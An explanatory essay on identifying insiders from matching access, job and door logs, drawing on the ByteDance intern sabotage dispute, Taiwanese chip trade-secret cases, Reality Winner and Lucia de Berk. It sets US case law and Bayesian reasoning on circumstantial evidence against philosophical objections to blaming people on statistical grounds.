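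A personal account makes it much easier to identify who acted, but it does not show what the person intended. In August 2026 China's top prosecution office publicised the case of an algorithm engineer, surnamed Wang, at a Beijing technology company. According to *AI算法工程师做内鬼 17小时清空公司AI游戏89TB数据* (2026), from the Hong Kong news outlet 星岛头条, his department had told staff three times that they would lose access to the old cluster and should move their data to a new one. On 3 September 2024 he logged in to the old cluster with his existing account and password, which still worked. He used full administrator rights to run a command that deleted another department's files, then went home. Maintenance staff stopped the command 17 hours later, after it had wiped 89 terabytes, including training material and model files.

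Wang said in his defence that he had thought nobody needed the data. The logs could not show whether he had believed this, so prosecutors turned to his messages. Wang had agreed to let an acquaintance use the company's computing power, and a month after the deletion he wrote to the acquaintance that he would dare to do it again. Prosecutors concluded that he had deleted the data to clear space for the acquaintance's model. A court sentenced him to five years and ten months in prison in March 2026, and a higher court rejected his appeal.

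### The ByteDance intern

ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese owner, dismissed an intern, Tian Keyu, in August 2024. It accused him of sabotaging colleagues' training runs, not of theft. The case is useful here because former colleagues have described how they traced problems in a computing cluster to one person's account, and because he disputes much of what they say he did.

The affair became public that October through messages on the Chinese app WeChat. ByteDance said rumours of damage to 8,000 GPUs and millions of dollars in losses were exaggerated, as TechNode's *Doctoral intern dismissed for disrupting ByteDance AI training* (2024) reports. In Futurism's translation (*Intern Fired by TikTok Owner for Sabotaging Its AI Model*), the company said the intern had "maliciously interfered with the model training tasks" of a research project. It said its commercial products and large models were unaffected.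 By then, people who said they had worked with him had posted their own versions of events on the code-sharing site GitHub. One of them, quoted in ChinaTalk's *ByteDance Intern Suxtnets 8000 GPUs*, accused him of attacking the cluster's code for two months.

On 5 November ByteDance sent staff a slightly fuller notice, which the Chinese outlet 申妈的朋友圈 summarises in *被字节开除的实习生、北大博士田柯宇，在世界模型领域创业* (2026). In it, ByteDance said the intern had acted in June and July 2024, by writing and altering code, because he was dissatisfied with how the team shared out resources. ByteDance then sued him in Beijing's Haidian District court for 8 million yuan, about $1.1 million, plus 20,000 yuan in expenses and a public apology, according to TechNode's *ByteDance sues former intern for alleged code tampering* (2024). Companies and employees often sue each other in China, but The Star's *ByteDance seeks US$1.1mil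 damages from intern in AI breach case* (2024) notes that a claim of this size against an intern is unusual.

#### How colleagues say they identified him

The fullest account comes from a statement that former colleagues put online on 12 October 2026, hours after a podcast released an interview with Tian. The Chinese technology outlet 字母榜 compares the statement with the interview in *田柯宇“投毒”疑云* (2026). The statement is one side's version, and no court is known to have ruled on it.

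According to the statement, a team training a video model called Goku had seen unexplained failures for months. On 30 July 2024 a member found altered code on one of its machines, in the part of a standard software library that feeds data to the model. The change shuffled the data differently on each machine, so nobody could repeat a run exactly. The team checked the machine's login record and found that only Tian and the machine's owner had logged in. When his manager asked why, Tian said he had wanted to study the code. The team had no further direct evidence and set the matter aside for the day.

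Their caution was reasonable, because interns do look at each other's code and an innocent visit could easily have left the same login. The record's usefulness also depended on how well the team knew when the change had happened. According to the statement, the sabotage scripts reset the dates of the files they altered. If so, the team could not use the file's date to tell which logins mattered. Someone might also have introduced the change without logging in to that machine, for example through a software package that several machines shared.

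The team reportedly found much stronger evidence the next day. Another member discovered scripts in Tian's personal directory with names such as "kill.py" and "clip_grad.py". Colleagues compared them with the failures of the previous months and say that they matched. Someone who had logged in out of curiosity would be unlikely to have such files. Administrators can usually write to other people's directories, so an investigator would also check which account created the files and when. The statement as reported does not describe such a check. ByteDance's security staff then questioned him, and the company dismissed him in August.

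Tian had been in the team's troubleshooting chat group and had attended its meetings. The former colleagues say he used what he learned there to adjust the code. An unsigned report from December 2024, *Ethical Challenges Related to the NeurIPS 2024 Best Paper Award*, makes the same accusation. It adds that the changes were inside containers, sealed software environments that the team's version-control system did not track. Its edit history therefore could not show who had made them.

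#### What Tian admits and disputes

IT之家's *挑战李飞飞* (2026) reports that Tian told Bloomberg he had shut down another intern's program to free computing power for others, and that this was wrong. On the podcast, he said the other intern had been taking colleagues' resources and stopping their programs, and that complaints to the team leader had changed nothing. He said he had asked GPT to write a program to freeze or stop the other intern's jobs. He denied planting a virus or touching anyone else's experiments.

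| Account | Period in 2024 | What it affected |
|---|---|---|
| Tian | About ten days, some five occasions | One other intern's programs |
| ByteDance | June and July | A research project's training tasks |
| Former colleagues | March to late July | An image project called LlamaGen, then Goku |

They also disagree about his conduct afterwards. ByteDance insiders told 申妈的朋友圈 that he repeatedly denied the sabotage, blamed other interns and went to the police to complain of false rumours. Tian says he never blamed anyone else. He says he went to the police, after checking with the company, to find out who had written posts about him, and that he had already apologised at a large internal meeting in late July.

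Tian has admitted that he interfered, so the dispute is now about how long he did so, how, and against whom. Job logs could help answer each question. If he stopped five jobs in ten days, the log should show about five of the other intern's runs ending abruptly, close to the times when Tian logged in. If he carried out the longer campaign, it should have left a trail across two projects.

Failures alone would not establish the longer version. The former colleagues say that Goku's training at first broke off every day or two. Z Finance's *双面田柯宇* (2026), another account based on their statement, gives the interval as two or three days and describes a cluster of about a hundred machines. If each machine held eight accelerators, a cluster that size would break down about once every two and a half days at Meta's overall rate of interruptions, without any interference. The colleagues say that training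 later could barely run for two or three hours. Interruptions would then be roughly 25 times as frequent as expected from Meta's rate. Ordinary hardware faults are a poor explanation for that, although a new cluster or faulty new software can be far less stable than Meta's was.

Investigators could also use the records to test his stated motive. Stopping a job releases its machines for other people to use. A frozen job keeps its machines until someone notices, and their accelerators draw little power in the meantime. Z Finance argues that the alleged sabotage wasted computing time instead of freeing it, and that LlamaGen used too few GPUs, under a hundred, to be hoarding them. If the power readings from those weeks survive, they would show how many of the affected machines sat idle.

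#### The lawsuit and the missing evidence

The court of first instance ordered Tian to pay 500,000 yuan for breach of contract. It rejected the 8 million yuan damages claim and the demand for a public apology, according to *被字节开除实习生田柯宇创业估值2亿美元 投毒事件双方说法分歧* (2026), published by 凤凰网科技, the technology desk of the Chinese news site Phoenix. That article and IT之家 both report that he also lost all his pay as an intern. Tian describes the 500,000 yuan as equal to three years' pay plus some of the company's legal costs, so it may already include the lost pay. He called the award fair. ByteDance appealed, and the appeal was still pending in mid-October 2026.

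The court had not published its judgment by then, so its reasons for rejecting the larger claim are unknown. It may have doubted the scale of the sabotage, the value of the lost computing time or the legal basis of the claim. The result does not show that Tian's shorter account is correct.

ByteDance's public statements are only a few sentences long and include no logs. Reese and colleagues cite the case as a sign that even junior staff could threaten AI models, but note that information about it is limited. The former colleagues have since published much more, including a fragment of altered code and what they present as a record of a change Tian made in March 2024. 凤凰网科技 looked up three people named as witnesses and found that two were joint first authors on Goku. This supports their claim to have been there but does not show that the code is genuine.

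Neither press comparison mentions a complete login record, a job log or a copy of Tian's directory that an outsider could examine. He had not responded to the new technical allegations when Z Finance published its account on 15 October.

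## The view that matching records are enough to act on

ByteDance dismissed Tian in August 2024, within weeks of his colleagues' reported discovery of the scripts. More than two years later, the case was still in the courts. Security teams and prosecutors who trust matching records would defend the quick dismissal. They think an owner has good reason to act if several separate records point to one person, and that an owner who waits for a witness will usually lose the evidence.

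### The argument from independent records

An insider chooses when to steal, often knows where the cameras are, and is allowed to be in the room. If employers could act only on a witness's account, the most careful thieves would be the least likely to face action. TSMC, the Taiwanese chipmaker, said in April 2026 that it "maintains a zero-tolerance policy" on breaches of its trade secrets, according to Associated Press' *Taiwan court sentences ex-Tokyo Electron staff to 10 years in TSMC* (2026).

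Investigators compare logs that a site keeps for ordinary reasons: door logs to keep strangers out, job logs because researchers share machines, and temperature logs to catch faults early. Different teams usually keep these logs, so someone who wanted to frame a colleague would have to alter each one, make the times agree, and hide the changes from the administrators. Honest mistakes seldom produce matching records either. A door reader with a slow clock will give the wrong time for a visit, but it will not make a laptop record activity on the same person's account at the same wrong time.

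The logs also date from before anyone was under suspicion, so suspicion could not have influenced the door system's record of a technician's badge. It can influence a witness's memory, since a colleague who has heard that the technician is in trouble may remember him as nervous that night.

Delay can lead to the loss of evidence, as it nearly did at one of TSMC's suppliers. Chen Li-ming, a former TSMC engineer, had moved to the Taiwanese subsidiary of Tokyo Electron, which makes chip-manufacturing equipment. From 2023 to 2025 he persuaded former colleagues to let him photograph confidential files, or to photograph them for him. A manager at the subsidiary, Lu Yi-yin, learned what he was doing and deleted the images in June 2025, according to *台積電洩密案／台灣東京威力行銷主管湮滅證據 獲緩刑3年定讞*, a report by the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網. The images then reappeared for reasons nobody has explained, and she told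 her employer. She received a suspended ten-month sentence for destroying evidence, and Chen received ten years.

TSMC reported the matter to the authorities on 8 July, and prosecutors acted against the suspects between 25 and 28 July, according to Focus Taiwan's *Ex-TSMC engineer gets 10-year sentence in tech leak case* (2026). Lu had therefore deleted the images before TSMC made its report. If the files had not reappeared, even a prompt report would have come too late to save them.

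Suspects can also leave the country. FBI agents arrested Zhang, the Apple engineer, as he was about to fly to China, and the OpenAI engineer charged over the conference-room recorder reportedly had a one-way ticket out of the US.

An employer can act on a match without accusing anyone, for example by copying a work laptop's drive or suspending an account for a few days. It can restore the account if the suspicion proves wrong. Dismissal and prosecution require much more evidence.

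### What US courts say about circumstantial evidence

US federal courts do not treat circumstantial evidence as inferior to direct evidence, though people often assume it is. The U.S. District Court for the District of Rhode Island, for example, instructs jurors that the law draws no distinction between the two in the weight they deserve.

The leading case is a tax case, *Holland v. United States* (1954), in which the Supreme Court reviewed the conviction of a married couple who ran a hotel. Prosecutors had no direct evidence that the couple had hidden income, but they showed that the Hollands' wealth had grown by about $32,000 in 1948, a year for which they had reported $10,211 in taxable income. The Hollands said they had been spending more than $100,000 in old savings, kept in a canvas bag, a suitcase and a metal box.

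Prosecutors could not disprove this directly, but they could show that it was hard to believe. In the years when the couple supposedly had this cash, they lost their furniture over an unpaid balance of $92.20. Mr Holland's tax returns, which went back to 1913, showed too little income for him to have saved that much.

The defence wanted the trial judge to tell jurors that circumstantial evidence must exclude every reasonable explanation except guilt. Justice Clark, writing for the Court, said the judge had been right to refuse. He accepted that circumstantial evidence can point to the wrong person, but said a witness can too. In both cases jurors weigh the chance that the evidence is right against the chance that it is misleading. If they are convinced beyond a reasonable doubt, the law can require no more. He also cited an earlier ruling that to demand more would be "tantamount to holding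 that skilful concealment is an invincible barrier to proof", an argument employers also make about careful insiders.

However, the opinion also contains warnings for employers. Clark considered this method of proof dangerous for innocent people and set conditions on its use. Prosecutors first had to establish what the couple owned at the start of the period, because every later figure depended on it. When a chip goes missing, the equivalent starting point is the last reliable stocktake. Prosecutors also had to investigate any explanation they could reasonably check. If they did not, the judge could treat it as true and stop the case before it reached the jury. Clark also worried about summary charts, because "bare figures have a way of acquiring an existence of their own". A manager could likewise give too much weight to a tidy timeline of badge entries.

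Lower courts applied the ruling widely. In 1962, a federal appeals court said in *United States v. J Nardiello* (OpenJurist) that the stricter rule "was once the law but it is so no longer". In *United States v. Nelson* (1969), the defendant wanted the jury told that it could not base one inference on another, and the Ninth Circuit refused. This matters a great deal in cases built on logs, where investigators may infer from a badge entry that the badge's owner was in the room, and from the owner's presence that the owner took the chip. Such a chain is permissible, but each step can still be wrong.

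The U.S. Supreme Court considered circumstantial evidence again in *Desert Palace, Inc. v. Costa* (2003). Catharina Costa was the only woman in her warehouse job at Caesars Palace, a Las Vegas casino. The casino dismissed her after a fight with a male colleague, who received a five-day suspension. She sued for sex discrimination, and the casino argued that she needed direct evidence to obtain a particular jury instruction. The justices unanimously disagreed. Quoting an earlier decision, Justice Thomas wrote that circumstantial evidence may be "more certain, satisfying and persuasive than direct evidence". He added that the Court had never doubted that such evidence could support a criminal conviction.

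In that case the principle worked against the employer. An engineer who believes her company investigated her because of her nationality can also use circumstantial evidence to prove it.

Neither ruling sets a standard for how good a particular match must be. Both apply to federal law, and some states are stricter. In New York, when the whole case is circumstantial, judges still tell jurors that the evidence must exclude every reasonable hypothesis of innocence.

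### The Nanya engineer

Nanya Technology, a Taiwanese maker of memory chips, identified a suspect by comparing three kinds of records. Yeh Yen-wei joined the company in 2022 and became a senior engineer in the division that develops new manufacturing processes. In 2025 he began talking to Chinese recruiters on WeChat. He hoped to work for ChangXin Memory, a Chinese chipmaker, according to 聯合新聞網. He resigned on 13 February 2026 and left on 15 April.

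Between those dates he went into a restricted office in the early hours of 28 March, late on 4 April and in the early hours of 5 April, all at weekends. He had brought a small action camera past security among some snacks, according to 聯合新聞網's *為帶槍投靠 南亞科工程師偷拍機密製程技術…洩露營業秘密判1年10月*. He logged in with his own account and password, opened documents about Nanya's manufacturing processes and filmed them. A computer's log of opened files would not show that someone had filmed the screen.

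The camera's Bluetooth and Wi-Fi transmitters were on, according to Tom's Hardware's *Engineer used 360-degree cam hidden in bag of snacks*. PetaPixel's *Man Accused of Hiding Insta360 Camera in Bag of Snacks* reports that the company's IT security staff detected the signals in a restricted area and investigators traced them to an Insta360 camera. The investigators then matched the camera's location and activity with Yeh's access records and other logs. Neither account explains how they located the camera. Office wireless networks can often estimate a device's rough position, because several receivers pick up its signal at different strengths.

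| Record | What it showed | What it left open |
|---|---|---|
| Wireless signals | A camera was on in a restricted area | Whose camera it was |
| Door record | Yeh's badge was in use at those hours | What he was doing there |
| Computer activity | Yeh's account opened process documents | Whether anyone copied them |

Each record has an innocent explanation. A visitor might have left a camera behind, and engineers do work at night and read documents about their own projects. The combination is much harder to explain, because the camera was on when Yeh was in the building and had the documents open.

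There may be fewer matches than there appear to be. Late on 4 April and early on 5 April could be one overnight visit, and the same 聯合新聞網 article mentions two visits in one sentence and three in another. The records would also have matched if somebody else had used Yeh's badge and password. Press accounts do not mention camera footage that would rule this out.

Accounts differ on how the investigation began. PetaPixel's starts with the wireless signals, while 聯合新聞網 reports that Nanya compared the records after Yeh had left without returning or deleting confidential material. Starting from the signals would have meant searching the records of everyone who might have been there, with more chances of an accidental match than if Nanya was testing an existing suspicion about a departing engineer.

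Prosecutors in New Taipei indicted Yeh on 10 August 2026 on charges of copying trade secrets for use in China and breach of trust, according to Focus Taiwan's *Ex-Nanya engineer indicted for illegally obtaining confidential data* (2026). Investigators had searched his home on 15 June. They found no evidence that he had passed the material to anyone, so prosecutors did not charge him with disclosing it. A forensic examination also indicated that the material had not reached anyone else.

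The three records could not have settled that question because they covered only events inside the building. Yeh had the images for about ten weeks between the last visit and the search, plenty of time to send 32 documents abroad. People who favour quick action can fairly call this a near miss.

In November, Taiwan's Intellectual Property and Commercial Court sentenced Yeh to one year and ten months in prison, suspended for four years. He must pay NT$2 million to the treasury, write a statement of repentance and attend five classes on the law. The judges considered that he was a first offender, had admitted the crime and had offered to compensate Nanya, which refused to settle. The judgment was not yet final when 聯合新聞網 reported it. Because Yeh confessed, the court did not have to decide whether the matching records alone would have been enough.

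### Reality Winner

Investigators in the case of Reality Winner, a contractor at a US National Security Agency (NSA) site in Georgia, had a list of six people and one fact that distinguished one of them from the others. On 30 May 2017 the news site The Intercept told the NSA that it had a classified report and gave it a copy. FBI agent Justin Garrick's *Affidavit in Support of Application for Arrest Warrant* (2017) describes what happened next.

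The agency's staff noticed that the pages looked folded or creased, which suggested that someone had printed the report and carried it out by hand. Auditors checked everyone who had accessed the report since its publication on about 5 May and found that six people had printed it, including Winner, who did so on about 9 May. They then examined the six people's desk computers and found that Winner had been in email contact with The Intercept, but found no such contact for the other five.

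The print log narrowed the list to six people but gave no reason to suspect one more than another. All six had printed the report, and at least five had presumably done so for their work. One of the six had also been in email contact with the outlet that received the report. Few people at an intelligence agency are likely to have written to that outlet, so the contact would be a surprising coincidence if someone else had leaked the report. Fortune (2017) considered these traces on work computers far more revealing than the printer's identifying dots on the leaked copy, though the dots attracted much of the press attention. Garrick's affidavit does not mention the dots.

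The email was weaker evidence than it may sound. Business Insider's *How federal authorities found the alleged NSA leaker Reality Leigh Winner* reports that Winner had asked for podcast transcripts, an ordinary request from a listener. It also says she emailed the document to The Intercept, but the affidavit describes her sending it by post. One of the other five could have done the same without ever emailing the outlet. The email mattered so much because only six people had printed the report. If 600 had, several of them might have contacted The Intercept about something.

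The records therefore gave agents a good reason to visit Winner first. On 3 June, two days after the NSA had notified the FBI, she admitted to Garrick at her home in Augusta that she had printed the report without needing it for her work, taken it out of the office and mailed it to the outlet. No record in the affidavit had shown that she mailed it. Agents arrested her that day, as the U.S. Department of Justice's *Federal Government Contractor in Georgia Charged With Removing and Mailing Classified Materials* confirms.

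Her lawyers later tried to exclude the interview, arguing that agents had questioned her without informing her of her rights. She pleaded guilty in June 2018 and was sentenced to five years and three months in prison.

### When the view is strongest

Whether the records are independent matters more than how many there are. A door log and a computer log are independent if different systems produce them from different actions. If one administrator can edit both, or if a single card opens the door and unlocks the computer, they are much closer to one record.

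An earlier case at Nanya shows how an independent record can clear someone. Prosecutors accused an engineer surnamed Lin, who left in May 2017, of breaking through the company's computer protection and copying 11.5 gigabytes to his phone at 11 p.m. on 2 May and 1 a.m. on 8 May. He said he had only charged the phone from a company computer. 聯合新聞網's *南亞科技38億元商業間諜案 跳槽工程師無罪* reports that Lin had finished work and gone home before both times, and that neither the door records nor the cameras showed him coming back. The court thought he might have left his phone charging at the office.

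The technical report showed that the phone had connected to the computer but not what it had done. Lin's phone did contain confidential files, but chat records showed that another former employee had sent them to him. The comparison of door and computer records that implicated Yeh also helped to clear Lin, and the district court acquitted him.

A short window helps because fewer people pass through a room in ten minutes than in seven weeks, so fewer will have an unusual badge entry by coincidence. The Winner audit covered more than three weeks, but print logs showed that only six people had printed the document, which made up for the longer window.

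The best addition to a match is a link between the suspect and the stolen item. In *United States v. Thomas*, as reported on vLex, investigators found marked money among the official funds in the defendant's charge. He said that if it was in his official drawer, somebody else had put it there. A copy of the model on the suspect's own drive can provide the same kind of link, as can a missing accelerator's serial number. The suspect may still have an innocent explanation for having the item, but investigators no longer have to rely on an access log alone to show that the suspect had it.

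Matching records are likely to be weaker evidence of theft for model weights than for hardware, because the thief may copy the model during a genuine job or through a shared account. Nanya was lucky that the camera's transmitters were on.

### The reply to coincidence

Critics point out that records can match by accident. People who trust matching records agree that single coincidences are common, but argue that several rarely occur together. If Yeh had been innocent, someone else's camera would have had to be running in a restricted area on two separate weekends, each time while he was there with process documents open and was preparing to leave for a job in China. The strength of such a combination also depends on how many people investigators compared, so it has to be calculated.

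They also point out that the pattern recurs in proven cases. Another Nanya engineer, surnamed Li, printed confidential slides on a Saturday when the office was empty, before interviewing with a Chinese company. *竊晶圓製程赴中國求職 南亞科前員工判1年10月* (林, 2024) reports that Taiwan's Supreme Court upheld his conviction in March 2024. But proven cases do not show how many honest engineers also come in at weekends.

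The reply is a good answer to the suggestion that the records match by pure chance, but it fails when one innocent event produces all of them, as a failing card could in the invented server example. Investigators therefore need to ask what single event could have produced them all and look for traces of it.

Employers can also point out that Yeh, Winner and Zhang all admitted what they had done when investigators followed up. However, the public hears about these cases because they led to charges. When a company questions an employee over a match and finds an innocent explanation, it has little reason to publish the result, so nobody outside such companies can say how often matching records lead them to the wrong person.

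## The view that access alone cannot identify a culprit

Statisticians, legal philosophers and defence lawyers doubt that access alone can identify a culprit. How often matching records point to the wrong person depends partly on how many other people could have produced the same match. Statisticians can estimate this, and many think investigators too rarely ask about it.

### The island problem

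Statisticians study the question with a puzzle about an island. One of the islanders has committed a crime, and the police know only that the culprit has a certain trait, such as red hair. They pick an islander at random and find that he has red hair. How likely is he to be the culprit?

In *Forensic identification*, Slooten and Meester (2012) trace the puzzle to *People v. Collins*, a California case about a couple who matched eyewitness descriptions. Prosecutors estimated that only one couple in 12 million would match, and the jury convicted. A higher court overturned the verdict in 1968, mainly because of flaws in the statistical reasoning.

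If there are N other islanders, and each has the trait with probability p, the chance that the red-haired man is guilty is 1/(1 + Np), where Np is the average number of innocent people who share the trait. Suppose 101 people can enter a machine room, and blurred footage shows the thief wearing a make of boot that one person in a hundred wears. Investigators pick a technician at random and find that she wears those boots. On average, one of the other 100 people does too, so the chance that she is the thief is one in two.

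Even a very rare trait may leave some doubt. If the estimate in *Collins* had been right, and two million other couples could have committed the crime, the chance that the accused couple did it would have been about 86%.

The formula is a special case of Bayes' rule, which works for any kind of evidence:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds of guilt before considering the evidence, and the posterior odds are the odds after. The technician's prior odds are 1 to 100. The probability of the boot evidence is 1 if she is the thief and 1 in 100 if she isn't, so the likelihood ratio is 100. Multiplying her prior odds by this ratio gives posterior odds of 1 to 1.

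This simple version assumes that the trait is no more common among her close colleagues than among everyone else. Suppose instead the clue is that the thief was in the building on a night when one employee in a hundred was there. If three of her colleagues always work the same nights as she does, then on average almost four innocent people fit the clue, and the chance that she is the thief drops from 50% to about 20%.

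How she became a suspect also matters. Slooten and Meester compare how likely investigators were to pick her if she was guilty with how likely they were to pick her if someone else was. If the real thief directed them to her, the simple formula overstates the strength of the evidence against her.

### Five people and a missing chip

Investigators can apply the same rule to a short access list. Suppose an accelerator disappears, door records show that five people entered the room while it could have been taken, and nothing yet distinguishes them. Investigators assign a 20% probability to the possibility that a record is wrong or that somebody entered without being recorded. They divide the other 80% equally, so each of the five starts with a 16% probability of being the thief.

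Footage then shows one of them, a technician, leaving with a bulky bag that he doesn't usually carry. Investigators judge this ten times more likely if he took the chip than if he didn't. Before the footage, the odds that he took it were 16 to 84, or about 0.19. Multiplying by ten gives odds of 1.9, or a probability of about 66%, which leaves roughly one chance in three that he is innocent.

A resale site's records later show that he sold an accelerator of the missing model that week. If only one honest technician in a thousand would have done so, and the thief almost certainly would, the likelihood ratio is about 1,000, and the odds that he is the thief rise to about 1,905 to 1.

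| Who took it | Door records only | After the bag | After the sale |
|---|---|---|---|
| The technician | 16% | 66% | 99.95% |
| Each of the other four | 16% | 7% | 0.01% |
| Someone else, or nobody | 20% | 8% | 0.01% |

The 20% is a guess, but it matters less as the evidence gets stronger. If investigators reserve 50% instead, the bag raises the probability of the technician's guilt to only 53%, but the sale still raises it to 99.9%.

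Multiplying the ratios assumes that the two pieces of evidence are independent, meaning that if he is innocent, the bag does not make the sale any more likely. That assumption fails if he repairs and sells second-hand accelerators in his spare time, because he would then have an honest reason both to carry bulky bags and to sell chips. If one such trader in five would have sold that model in that week, the sale is only five times likelier if he is guilty. The probability that he is guilty is then about 90%, and the chance that he is innocent has risen from about one in 1,900 to almost one in ten. Even 90% is too high, because the calculation still gives the bag its full original weight.

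In *Healthcare serial killer or coincidence?*, a report commissioned by the forensic statistics section of the Royal Statistical Society (RSS), Green, Gill and colleagues (2022) explain how to avoid this error. Investigators should calculate each new ratio given the evidence they have already counted. This is hard to do because few sites know how many of their technicians trade in used chips.

### The prosecutor's fallacy

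In the boot example, the chance that the technician is innocent is one in two, even though only one innocent person in a hundred wears the boots. Concluding that the chance is one in a hundred is a mistake lawyers call the prosecutor's fallacy. It confuses the probability of the evidence if someone is innocent with the probability that they are innocent given the evidence. Green and colleagues compare it to confusing the chance that a dog has four legs with the chance that a four-legged animal is a dog.

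They show the size of the error with a medical test. One person in 1,000 has a disease. The test detects nine cases in ten and wrongly gives a positive result for one healthy person in a hundred. Among a million people, 900 sick people and 9,990 healthy people will test positive, so someone with a positive result has only about one chance in 12 of being ill. Few employees steal, so a search through all staff records for signs of theft would raise false alarms in the same way.

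The problem remains even when the probability of a coincidence is very small. A one-in-ten-million coincidence is unlikely to happen to any particular nurse, but it will happen to some of the world's many millions of health workers. If investigators start with the person it happened to, that person may be unlucky rather than guilty.

In 1988 a Maryland judge acquitted Jane Bolding, an intensive-care nurse accused of killing patients with potassium chloride, saying that the state had at most placed her at the scene. She had been the primary nurse during 57 cardiac arrests, while no other nurse had more than five in comparable periods. An epidemiologist put the chance of a coincidence at one in 100 trillion. But nobody had seen her inject anyone, and the judge had excluded a confession that police obtained unlawfully during a 23-hour interrogation.

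Under US rules on lie-detector tests at work, access alone is also not enough for reasonable suspicion. Green and colleagues quote a similar point that Baroness Hale made in a 2011 UK Supreme Court case on industrial disease: if a town has twice as many blue taxis as yellow ones, a taxi that runs someone over is more likely to be blue, but that does not prove it was.

### Why a high probability may not justify blame

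Philosophers have a deeper objection, which applies even if every number is right. L. Jonathan Cohen, a British philosopher, set out an example in 1977. In a common version, 1,000 people watch a show but only 300 have paid. The organisers pick a spectator, John, and sue him for the price of a ticket. They have no evidence about him except that he was there. There is a 70% chance that he didn't pay, and a civil claim only has to be more likely true than not. Yet most people think John should win. If this evidence were enough, the organisers could also sue all the other spectators and collect from the 300 who paid.

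Criminal courts require far more certainty, but a stricter threshold does not remove the problem. Smith, in *Against Legal Probabilism*, quotes an objection the English lawyer Thomas Starkie made in 1824. Starkie wrote that convicting at any fixed probability short of certainty means accepting that some innocent person will be sacrificed so that the rest can be punished.

In *Belief, Credence, and Norms* (2014), the philosopher Lara Buchak uses an example to examine what it takes to blame someone. You leave a room and return to find your phone stolen. Only Jake and Barbara were there. If you know that men are ten times more likely than women to steal phones, the chance that Jake took it is 10 in 11, or about 91%. Buchak argues that you may bet on Jake but may not blame him, because you know nothing about him in particular.

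Now suppose that men and women steal equally often, and that a witness who is right 90% of the time says she saw Jake take the phone. The probability that he took it is slightly lower than before, but Buchak thinks you can now reasonably believe he did it and blame him. She concludes that blame depends on believing that someone did wrong, and that a high probability cannot always support such a belief. On her account, even a probability of 99.9% would not be enough if it came only from statistics about people like Jake.

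She suggests that the difference may lie in what caused the evidence. Jake's guilt may have caused him to look guilty, but it did not cause him to be a man. Thomson (1986), in *Liability and Individualized Evidence*, had already asked for such a causal link. In her example, a taxi forces Mrs Smith off the road at night, and she knows only that the town has two taxi companies, Red Cab and Green Cab. In the version given in MIT OpenCourseWare's course notes, Red Cab runs 60% of the taxis. That share has no causal connection with the accident, whereas red paint on Mrs Smith's car might have one.

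*Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge* (Enoch, Spectre and Fisher, 2012) proposes a different test, called sensitivity. A belief is sensitive if the person would not have held it had it been false. If a bus from another company had caused the crash, a fairly reliable witness would probably not have blamed the Blue Bus Company. But someone who blamed Blue Bus because it runs most of the town's buses would have blamed it anyway.

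Presence on an access list fails these tests when the person had an ordinary reason to be there. A technician who came in to replace a fan would be on the list whether or not she took a chip, because her entry alone created the door record. But if she sold a chip whose serial number matches the missing one, the theft probably led to the sale.

The distinction can matter even when the probabilities are identical. In the five-person example, the probability that the technician was the thief rose to 66% because he was carrying a bag. Suppose investigators had instead learned that he was about to resign, and that departing staff were ten times likelier than others to steal. The calculation would be the same, but they would suspect him because he belonged to a group, and every honest person who resigned would fall under the same suspicion.

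### The reply that all evidence is statistical

Critics answer that eyewitness testimony is statistical too, because trusting a witness who is right 90% of the time means relying on how often such witnesses are right. Shaviro, in *Statistical Probability Evidence and the Appearance of Justice*, suggests that the only difference may be how visible the risk of error is. If 24 of 25 prisoners in a yard attacked a guard, everyone can see the 4% chance of convicting the wrong man. The risk with an eyewitness may be greater, but nobody quantifies it. *Statistical Evidence* (2022), an article in a Florida law review, goes further and argues that statistical evidence alone should be enough even for a criminal conviction.

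Buchak responds that people do not treat the two kinds of evidence alike when they blame one another. Whether Jake deserves blame should not depend on whether someone has just described the witness as a lottery. This is a good account of ordinary practice, but it doesn't prove that the practice is right. She accepts that her opponents could call for changing it. Schulz, in *Decisions about Blame and Punishment*, also doubts that blame and betting need separate rules.

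In a later paper, *Does Legal Epistemology Rest on a Mistake?*, Enoch and his colleagues concede to their critics that their account of knowledge cannot justify the legal rule by itself, and say they never thought it could. A court that cared more about sensitivity than accuracy might convict more innocent people. Enoch and Fisher therefore add an argument about incentives in *Sense and “Sensitivity”*. If a company dismissed everyone who was on shift when a chip vanished, honest staff would lose their jobs along with the thief, so the rule would give nobody a reason to be honest.

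The case of Reality Winner, the NSA contractor, shows how a strict version of the philosophers' view could lead investigators to dismiss useful evidence. Her email to The Intercept about its podcast led agents to the right person, but it was poor evidence by the sensitivity test, because she would presumably have sent it whether or not she later leaked a report.

Buchak can accept that result, because deciding whom to interview first is closer to a bet than to blame. An employer can likewise use probabilities to decide whose records to examine, and wait for a trace of the theft itself before accusing anyone. But the line between investigating and accusing is not always clear. In Buchak's example, a shopkeeper watches a teenager closely because teenagers often steal. The shopkeeper may be sensibly protecting his stock, but the teenager will feel accused. An engineer whose account is the only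 one under review may feel the same.

### Lucia de Berk

A Dutch case shows that attendance records can mislead a court. Lucia de Berk was a nurse at the Juliana Children's Hospital in The Hague, where colleagues had gossiped about her difficult childhood and striking personality. When a child in her care died suddenly, the hospital treated the death as suspicious and looked for others. In March 2003 a court sentenced her to life in prison. An appeal court convicted her in 2004 of seven murders and three attempted murders, although nobody had seen her harm a patient.

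The shift rotas seemed to incriminate De Berk. She had worked 142 of the 1,029 shifts on her ward at the children's hospital, and all eight recorded incidents happened during those shifts. An incident meant that a patient needed resuscitation, whether or not the patient survived. She had also worked on two wards of the Red Cross Hospital, where six of 19 incidents happened during her shifts.

#### How investigators chose the incidents

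According to Gill, Groeneboom and de Jong (2010), in *Elementary Statistics on Trial (the case of Lucia de Berk)*, investigators produced these figures by discarding incidents outside de Berk's shifts and relabelling others without a clear reason. They also relied heavily on the memories of staff who knew she was the suspect. *Statistical issues in Serial Killer Nurse cases* (2021) reports that several medical experts classified incidents as suspicious explicitly because she had been present. As a result, the rota seemed to show that suspicious incidents happened when she was there.

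The number of incidents on the children's ward was not unusual. There had been none the year before, but more the year before that, when the ward had a different name. The hospital's director had not told investigators about those earlier incidents.

#### One in 342 million

Prosecutors asked Henk Elffers, a law psychologist with statistical training, whether chance could explain the pattern. He assumed that an incident was equally likely in every shift, whoever was on duty. For each ward, he calculated the probability that at least as many incidents would fall in the nurse's shifts as actually did. He multiplied the result for the children's ward by 27, because any of its 27 nurses might have attracted attention. He then multiplied the three wards' results together and got one in 342 million.

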